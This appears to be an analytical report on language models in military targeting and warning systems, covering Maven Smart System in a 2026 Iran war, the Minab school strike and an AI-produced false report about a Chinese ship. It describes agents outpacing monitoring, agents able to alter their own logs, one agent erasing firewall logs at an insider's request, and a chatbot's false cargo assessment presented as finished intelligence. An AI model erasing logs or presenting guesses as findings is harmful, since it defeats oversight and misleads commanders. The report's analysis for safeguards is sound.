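# General-purpose AI in military cyber, warning and command systems

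## How a model becomes part of a military decision

General-purpose AI models learn from very large and varied collections of data and can then do many tasks that nobody built them for, such as summarising reports, writing code, comparing plans or operating other software. Most of those in military use are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Armed forces are connecting them to command and control, the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns what is happening and gives orders. Such a connection is a coupling, which means that people or machines act on what the model produces.

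Some of the known cases involve systems in service. The US military used the Maven Smart System, its main software for viewing intelligence and choosing targets, in the 2026 war with Iran. US Army Cyber Command uses AI agents, and some drones take direction from general-purpose models. Another case is a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. Researchers have also had models write operational plans and play out nuclear crises. The same questions arise in early warning (the satellites, radars and command centres that detect a missile attack) and nuclear command and control (the systems for deciding on and ordering the use of nuclear weapons), with less time to answer them. Governments have agreed that a human will decide on nuclear use. The cases also include a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic.

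### One decision, from sensor to assessment

Suppose an air force wants to disable an enemy radar station. A satellite photographs the site, an aircraft picks up its transmissions, and a unit on the ground reports the vehicles around it. Intelligence officers compare these and enter the station in a database of possible targets. In the American procedure, which the analyst Vincent Carchidi outlines in Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, that database holds thousands of entries, along with no-strike lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target to a munition. A lawyer advises on the consequences of a strike, but the commander decides. Planners turn the database into a war plan, operations officers break the plan into orders for the air units, and crews fly the missions. Afterwards analysts study images and mission reports to judge whether the radar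 still works, and their findings inform the next round of targeting.

The commander's staff are the officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders. Each complete option they propose is called a course of action. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the work into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

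*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the timetable for planned American air strikes in hours before the day of flying. Guidance runs from hour 72 to hour 60, target development from hour 60 to hour 36, and the matching of weapons, aircraft and crews from hour 48 to hour 18. The orders are finished by hour 12. Three or four days therefore pass between the guidance from above and the strike, on a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. A faster procedure exists for targets that turn up unexpectedly, but only a few aircraft stand by for it.

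Much of the delay is clerical. Staffs have built the target list largely in spreadsheets and slides, and copies at different headquarters stop matching. If new information moves a building to the no-strike list while one planner is still working from yesterday's copy, the building can be bombed even with no AI involved. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Software that can read and write documents in any format is clearly attractive for this work.

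### Language models, agents and older military software

Weapons have been partly automated for decades. In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, whose programmed rules let them engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator had switched that mode on. Early Tomahawk missiles steered themselves by comparing the ground below with stored terrain maps, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. These systems had great autonomy within a very small range of tasks. A radar tracker turns echoes into positions and speeds, and an image recogniser turns a picture into labels, usually with a confidence score for each.

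A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the network predicts a piece of text wrongly. In use, the model calculates how likely each possible word fragment is to come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Further training, partly on people's ratings, turns the model into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, contrasts such general-purpose systems with software for one specific function.

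A language model's breadth is useful but makes it harder to test. Engineers can run an image recogniser on ten thousand photographs of tanks and measure how often it fails, though the figure may not hold in a desert war if the photographs show European winters. No single error rate describes a language model, because there is no limit to the tasks people can give it. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, puts scope first among the matters a commander should consider, meaning whether people have defined what the system is for and understand it. Language models also make errors of a different form: a radar tracker may report an aircraft that is not there, but a language model can also write a plausible paragraph about that aircraft's mission.

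Language models suit only some steps in the strike on the radar station. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can reliably choose weapons and plan the tactics of a mission. They recommend assigning aircraft to targets with scheduling algorithms like those parcel companies use. They see a use for language models in writing the free-text instructions that accompany the orders, and in preparing versions of those documents for allies. This division of labour is consistent with the history in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), which traces military decision support back to expert systems and fixed databases. Language models add conversation and coherent summaries to these older tools.

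An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search or an email account. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries out the request and returns the result as text. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or hits a limit. Because the model outputs only text, it can delete a file or transmit an order only through the program, using whatever access people have given that program.

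### The parts of a coupling

Several components lie between the model and the outside world, and someone has to design each one. For the radar station, they might look like this.

| Part | In the example | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Images, intercepted signals, unit reports, the target database | A record is years out of date |
| Model | Summarises the reports or drafts options | It supplies a detail that no report contains |
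| Tools and permissions | Search of the database, write access to the target list, a link to the order system | Access is wider than the task requires |
| Display | The map or text on an officer's screen | It shows a conclusion without the reports behind it |
| Human approval | An officer must agree before an order leaves | The officer has a few seconds, or only the display to go by |
| Log | A record of inputs, outputs, tool use and approvals | It is too long to read, or the agent can alter it |
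| Fallback | The system stops, or the staff take over by hand | Nobody has practised the manual method |

The fullest official treatment of these parts is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is cyber security guidance and does not cover the use of force, but much of it also applies to military decisions. The agencies recommend that designers or operators decide which actions need human approval and never leave that decision to the agent. Agents should not be able to write to their own logs. When a situation is uncertain, the system should stop and refer it to a person, and operators should be able to restore an earlier, trusted version of the system. The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which weakens every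 safeguard that depends on monitoring.

The agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they open the same document by observing that agents increasingly operate in the defence sector and support "mission-critical capabilities", and they do not reconcile this with their advice.

### Informing, proposing and acting

A model can inform a military decision, propose one, or act on one. It informs when it describes a situation, for instance by condensing forty overnight reports into a paragraph stating that a radar began transmitting again at three in the morning. It proposes when it recommends what to do, for instance by listing three ways to disable the radar and ranking a night strike first. It acts when it does something through tools, such as entering the strike in the tasking system and sending the order to a squadron. *Red Lines and Grey Zones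 in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, makes nearly the same distinction between chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act.

A system that can carry out an action may still need a person's approval first. Maven passes fire orders to artillery units through software, but only "upon human approval", as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. A single platform can also automate some tasks more than others. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists AI-assisted tasks from fusing intelligence to estimating damage and stresses that the level of automation varies among them.

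Official policy has concentrated on weapons. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They reject the assumption behind this gap, that such software preserves human judgement because it only shapes the use of force. The opposite view, that these models are support tools under human control, appears in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* and is common among developers. That view describes who is responsible well enough but does not fully account for the models' influence, since a commander can turn down any option on the screen but cannot choose one the model left off or weigh a report the summary omitted.

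### Why permissions matter as much as ability

The effect of a model's mistake depends on the tools and permissions the model has. Suppose a model misreads a report and writes that a vehicle park contains missile launchers. In a chat window without tools, the mistake is a sentence that an officer may or may not believe. If the model can also read the target database, it may find two old entries that seem to fit and cite them as support. If it can also write drafts, it can add the vehicle park to a list of pending targets, from which somebody can still remove it. If it can send orders, it can send one based on the mistake. The model's weights and its understanding of the original report are the same in every case.

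The progression follows a scale that Safin and Balta (2026) designed with government offices in mind, in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. Its five levels are reasoning over supplied text, using harmless local tools, reading outside sources without changing them, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are hard to undo. They argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who authorised it. This point has more force in war than in an office, because an officer's approval of a missile launch settles who is responsible but doesn't make the missile any easier to recall.

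According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A more capable model might have spotted the trick, but no agent could have changed the logs without access to them.

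Supervision can also vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to work without its user. It keeps the model, tools and request fixed and changes only the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who only watches. Such scales go back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). Most current evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability tests, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A high test score is little evidence of how much a model can do unsupervised in a particular headquarters.

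A model's ability still matters. Commanders have more reason to give wide permissions to a model that makes fewer errors, and a more capable agent may combine its tools in ways its designers did not foresee. According to Safin and Balta, the less chance a person has to correct an agent's errors, the more narrowly designers must in practice limit what it can access.

### How an error gets through

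A simple product gives the share of outputs that are wrong and still lead to action:

error rate × share missed by the first check × share missed by the second check × …

As an illustration, a model might produce 1,000 outputs a day, of which 2 per cent, or 20, are wrong. Two officers check every output, and each misses 10 per cent of the errors. If they work independently, the share of outputs that are wrong and pass both checks is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent, which is about one error every five days. If the second officer instead trusts the first, the second check catches nothing and two errors a day, or 0.2 per cent of outputs, are acted on, even though the procedure on paper is the same.

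Strictly, the last factor should be the chance that the second check fails *given that the first has failed*. Engineers who study human error in nuclear power stations have a standard way to estimate it, from a 1983 handbook. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, condense the handbook's equations into one. If *k* is the failure rate of the second step on its own and *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, the chance that the second step also fails is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*. With *k* at 10 per cent, the illustrative figures become:

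| Dependence of the second check on the first | *d* | Errors the second check misses | Errors reaching action per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.29 |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 23% | 0.46 |
| High | 0.5 | 55% | 1.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2 |

The values of *d* are conventions, and Yang and Park stress that the handbook gave no documented basis for them. Their own estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, ranged from about 0.2 to 1 across eight pairs of tasks. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and the tasks did not involve reviewing AI output. Dependence tended to be weaker when the two tasks used different parts of the control display, which suggests that giving a second checker a different screen and different sources might reduce it.

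*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which hospital staff carried out more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent of checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that military officers will check less because they believe the system has already cross-checked everything. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have also studied in experiments.

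Faster output lets more errors through, both because there are more outputs to check and because officers have less time for each. At 10,000 outputs a day and the same 10 per cent miss rate, the two independent officers let through two errors a day, as many as the dependent pair did at 1,000. But in an eight-hour shift, an officer can spend 29 seconds on each of 1,000 outputs and under three seconds on each of 10,000, so the miss rate would probably rise.

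The fair comparison is with the manual process, which also produces errors, including those from the outdated spreadsheets. A shared database that removes copying mistakes could lower the total even if the model adds new ones. The product also counts a misspelt name and a hospital on the target list as one error each, so a low total can still include a serious one. It covers only errors visible in the material being checked. If a model leaves a crucial report out of its summary, two careful officers can approve every sentence and still miss the omission unless one of them checks the original reports.

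## Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air and missile strikes on Iran. American headquarters used the Maven Smart System to work on their targets. It is a single program that contains most of the parts of a coupling: data feeds, models, a display and a step for human approval. One of the models was Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Pentagon officials have often described the program in public, but most public information about Claude's part in the war comes from unnamed sources.

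### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to combat units. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones had recorded so much video that analysts never reviewed some of it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place soon afterwards. According to CSIS, the project has many lines of work, including software that recognises targets in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which officers see and use the results, along with data from many other sources.

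The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2020, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*. By the exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people could match an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. In May 2024, the Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for the system, which it still called a prototype, Thropp (2024) reported. The system was in use in the Iran war less than two years later.

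### From a sensor to a strike

CSIS reconstructed how the system works from Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and the interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In 2024 the system at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew data from 179 sources, by Manson's count. People in the industry told CSIS the number has since risen significantly. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents often come in incompatible formats. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places.

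Image-recognition models then search the video and satellite pictures. When a model detects a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. The detections go onto a shared map, which also shows friendly forces and the civilian population. Everyone sees the same live version, which should prevent the mismatched spreadsheets of the manual process, but any error in the underlying records also appears on every user's map.

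A user can select a detection on the map and propose it as a target. An algorithm recommends and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this sequence used to run across eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

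| Step | What the software contributes | Part of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sensor feeds and documents in one place | Can read the documents |
| Image recognition | Boxes and labels around possible targets | None |
| Shared map | Detections, friendly forces and civilians in one view | Can answer questions about it |
| Target nomination | A candidate target for officers to review | Reported, but accounts differ on how much |
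| Ranking of strike assets | A list of options by time, distance and fuel | None in CSIS's account, which describes a separate algorithm |
| Order | Transmission to a unit after human approval | None in CSIS's account |
| Assessment | Sensor views of the damage | None in CSIS's account |

Most of this chain would therefore work without a language model, and much of it did before Palantir added one. The tenfold gains that officials credit to image recognition also come from the older technology.

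### What the language model adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Business customers can choose among many models there, but Maven runs on classified networks, where few are available. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on those networks, under an arrangement Palantir announced in November 2024. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, later admitted that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", a weakness that became urgent when the department banned Anthropic's products in a dispute over their use.

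CSIS lists several tools that rely on the model. Maven Threads lets users upload and analyse documents. Maven Agent Studio gives users interactive assistants that can access their organisation's information and software tools. Maven Logic requires no programming and lets users build functions that run on a language model. An officer might, for example, build a function that extracts unit names and places from every incoming report. This would save a lot of typing, but a badly worded instruction would cause the same mistake in every report. Another tool helps staff apply the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies. This process is slow, and a model can help by searching the policies.

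Sean Batir is a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. He told Manson about uses closer to combat, in which language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image recognisers. A person would struggle to compare every vehicle movement in a province over six months.

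Palantir's demonstrations show how the parts might fit together. In a fictional scenario from 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and starts parts of the plan from the same window. In a Palantir blog post from March 2026, detections from drone sensors go to an agent, which recommends next steps. If an agent in such a system receives only the detections, it cannot tell whether an image recogniser has mistaken a bus for a missile carrier, and would base its recommendations on the error.

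These tools inform and propose, in the terms of the previous section. Whether any of them can act depends on the tools and permissions users give the assistants in Agent Studio, and CSIS does not report these.

### The claims about speed

American forces hit 1,000 targets on the opening day, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. CSIS puts the number for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000 and calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier figure. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, or about 325 without the opening day. This is consistent with another CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three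 weeks.

These strike counts depend on much besides planning software. Planners had been adding to the list of Iranian targets for years before the war, so part of the work behind the opening day was already done. Aircraft, crews and munitions also limit how many targets a force can hit in a day. The later fall to a third of the opening rate therefore doesn't show that Maven became slower, and the opening rate is a poor measure of how much time the software saved. Al-Monitor assumes that Maven played a central role in the pace, but reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system performed.

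The claim about language models in particular comes from one unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If both gains applied to the same work, it would go fifty times faster. They probably apply to different tasks, which would make the total gain much smaller. Suppose handling one target takes 100 minutes: 60 to find it in images, 30 to read and write reports, and 10 for an officer to review and approve it. A tenfold gain would cut the search to 6 minutes and a fivefold gain would cut the paperwork to 6, but the review would still take 10. The whole process would then take 22 minutes, about four and a half times faster than before, and review would make up nearly half of it.

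The official's account leaves unclear which tasks became faster, when timing started and stopped, and what the comparison was. It also doesn't cover accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates from before or after to support this. Sources who spoke to Bloomberg made a narrower claim that is easier to believe. They said that work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Stanley has similarly said that commanders once waited hours for satellite images and now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

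According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needs a better way to plan operations around its stock of munitions over the next 90 days.

### Reports about Claude's role in the war

Soon after the war began, news reports credited Claude with a large part in the targeting. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven, using Claude, had suggested targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by strategic importance. One of the Post's sources said that the pairing had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". The Jerusalem Post, which cites The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Claude itself had suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates.

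The difference between those versions matters because Maven contains many kinds of software. The opening of the Washington Post article, which OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* reproduces, attributes both the insights from classified data and the targeting to Maven. An image recogniser or an ordinary database may have produced any given coordinate. Claude could also have simply looked up coordinates, which involves no judgement about what to attack.

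Other reporting describes a smaller role for Claude. According to The New York Times (2026), it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. RUSI says that much of the public discussion is a misunderstanding and that no algorithm takes in raw data and delivers a finished, approved target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and less for fixed sites it has already identified. According to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed only that his forces use "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans make the final decision.

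Much of the disagreement comes from loose wording. A point of interest is a place that deserves a closer look, a suggested target is a place that officers should consider attacking, and an approved target is one that a commander has decided to attack. Claude could have supplied many of the points of interest and some of the suggested targets without approving any. This reading is consistent with the Times's account and most of the Post's, but it doesn't establish how much officers relied on the suggestions. RUSI, which is sceptical of the more dramatic claims, also considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. A ranking can influence a decision even if a person gives every formal approval, since officers with limited time will probably start at the top of the list. No official has published how many of the 13,000 targets began as a model's suggestion, or how many suggestions the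 staff rejected.

Even less is public about an earlier operation, the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. According to news reports that CSIS cites, the Pentagon also used Claude in that operation, through an unspecified Palantir system. Semafor mentions Maduro as an example of the unknown or moving targets that AI helps to find. Neither account establishes what Claude received or produced.

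### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. According to EconoTimes, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 168, and Iranian state media reported 182.

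The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media. Amnesty found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the base. This suggests that the attackers meant to hit the building but misidentified it.

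Many outlets trace the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the military's records of foreign installations and still listed the school as part of the base. According to Just Security, a website on law and security policy, officers at Central Command reportedly used that record to set the coordinates without checking it against current images or intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the record as early as 2019, yet the military continued to revalidate the school as a target.

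Reviewers who all consult the same record are not independent of one another, so repeated validation can be a weaker safeguard than it appears. A web search or a recent satellite image would have been an independent check. Nobody has published what the reviewers looked at.

The official inquiries remain unfinished or unpublished. A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. An official attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years and had several layers, according to KEYT. In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration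 had neither directly accepted blame nor released findings. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date, and Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

Whether AI contributed is harder to establish. The New York Times reported that investigators examined the possibility. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. RUSI also calls the outdated record a human error, though its analysts think AI tools almost certainly helped track the target, model it or choose weapons for it. Lawfare argues that the Pentagon's own practice is at fault and that the use of AI is the wrong issue.

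Bloomberg's later investigation, as EconoTimes summarises it, links Maven to the strike more directly. People involved in the internal review said that the old record was still in military files and that Maven then recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, which would be automation bias. The specialists who assess the risk to civilians had not examined the site, which Bloomberg connected to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

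The two accounts are closer than they seem. Semafor's sources say people created the wrong record and failed to correct it, and Maven may then have passed it on in a form that officers trusted too much. Bloomberg's account rests on unnamed people and concerns Maven as a whole, and EconoTimes' summary of it does not mention Claude. Recommending a fixed site from a database does not require a language model, so even if Maven did list the school, that would not show that Claude was involved. It has not been established whether any language model handled the school's record. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding.

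Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. AI could make targeting safer here because software can compare thousands of old records with current maps, which no staff has time to do by hand.

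Even with these changes, officials say, Maven cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases itself. This protects the databases from a model's mistakes, but somebody has to follow up each warning and change the record. In 2019 an analyst gave such a warning, and nobody changed the record.

### Growth since the start of the war

Maven has spread quickly despite the unfinished inquiry. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir had claimed that the number of users doubled every six months. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that rate would match Mazol's figure for January but give about 127,000 in September, so growth may have slowed a little. Many of these users are not involved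 in choosing targets.

All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region or field, now use the system, as do some NATO allies. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October the Marine Corps told its organisations to give authorised personnel at every level their own accounts, under a licence that took effect on the first of the month. A source told Vincent that the Marines would get access at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels.

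Maven's uses are also broadening. Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that the Pentagon was adding supply chains, budgets and force readiness to it, Defense One reported. This gives officers a single view of a campaign, from fuel to targets, but leaves them fewer separate systems to turn to if Maven fails or contains a wrong record.

In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For the 2027 fiscal year it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles. CSIS does not give Maven's share of that request. Both systems are part of a larger plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. As of April 2025, the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that plan, according to the Government Accountability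 Office, Congress's auditor. Computing power is another constraint. Mazol said the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it is asking Congress to fund secure ones.

On 9 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record has its own place in the defence budget and is much harder to abandon than a prototype. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office. That office had previously managed the text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the image-recognition models. Neither Harper in September nor Vincent in October reported that the change to a program of record was complete.

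## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Just before the operation, officials reportedly found that an analyst had produced the report with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The incident became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It happened in the same war as the Minab strike, in which nobody has established that a language model had any part.

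### How the report came about

The information about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess the information, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's article in detail. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

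CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The answer may have been much the same either way, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The difference matters more for security, because typing classified intercepts into a public chatbot would itself be a serious breach. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the signals intelligence as stored in government databases, which is more consistent with an internal tool but doesn't prove it was one.

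Cargo is hard to identify even for a person with the right documents. Many industrial goods are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Spectrometers and gyroscopes, for example, can make guided missiles more precise (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran*, 2025). A hypothetical manifest might list only "vacuum pumps", which could be going to a food factory or a uranium enrichment plant. A language model can write a fluent explanation for either destination, and the wording of the question may influence which one it gives.

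### What the sources said

The account rests on four unnamed people whom CNN described as familiar with the episode. CNN's report shows that they did not all make the same claims. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces several paragraphs of that report.

| Claim | Support in CNN's report |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
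| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Similar AI errors have happened elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |
| The true nature of the cargo | CNN could not find out |

Three people therefore described how far the forces had got, and only one described both the boarding party and the aircraft. People "familiar with the episode" may have taken part in it or heard about it afterwards. Four people who had all read the same internal summary would be much weaker evidence than four who had each seen a different part of the operation.

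Some retellings make the account look firmer or more dramatic. Ynet attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, whereas CNN wrote that officials examined the analyst's report. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, describes the planned interception as a near attack on the ship.

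### The response in Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that Central Command also had no immediate comment.

Within days, three Democratic senators called for investigations of this incident and the Minab strike, as reported in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons are the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed forces and defence spending. They asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give unrestricted access to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments. The senators also wanted the inspectors general to find out whether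 the military had kept other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting from the public.

The letter is not independent confirmation. The senators' positions give them access to classified briefings, but for this incident they cited "a public report" and wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination". IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. The senators complained more broadly that the administration had put fast adoption of AI ahead of controls on its use, citing its revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 directive on AI in national security.

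Chinese commentators treated the incident as a reason for cooperation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to set up mechanisms that keep technical failures from becoming security crises. He said this would not require them to share military models or sensitive data. The story carried extra weight because President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, six days after CNN published it.

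### A failure of informing

The chatbot's text reached people who had the authority to launch aircraft, and they believed it. The chatbot itself took no action, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that it could have ordered an interception, or even sent the report to anyone without the analyst, so tighter permissions would not have helped.

The second use of AI probably made the text easier to believe. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers usually trust that format because they associate it with the work that normally goes into it. When an analyst writes a weak report without AI, gaps and awkward wording may warn the reader, but a language model can remove those signs without improving the evidence.

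Rewriting can also change what a text claims. If the chatbot's first answer said that the cargo "may include" nuclear components, and the formatted version said that it "includes" them, the formatting would have turned a suspicion into a finding. It is unknown whether this happened. An investigator could check by comparing the two outputs, if the analyst's software logged them.

### Where a check could have worked

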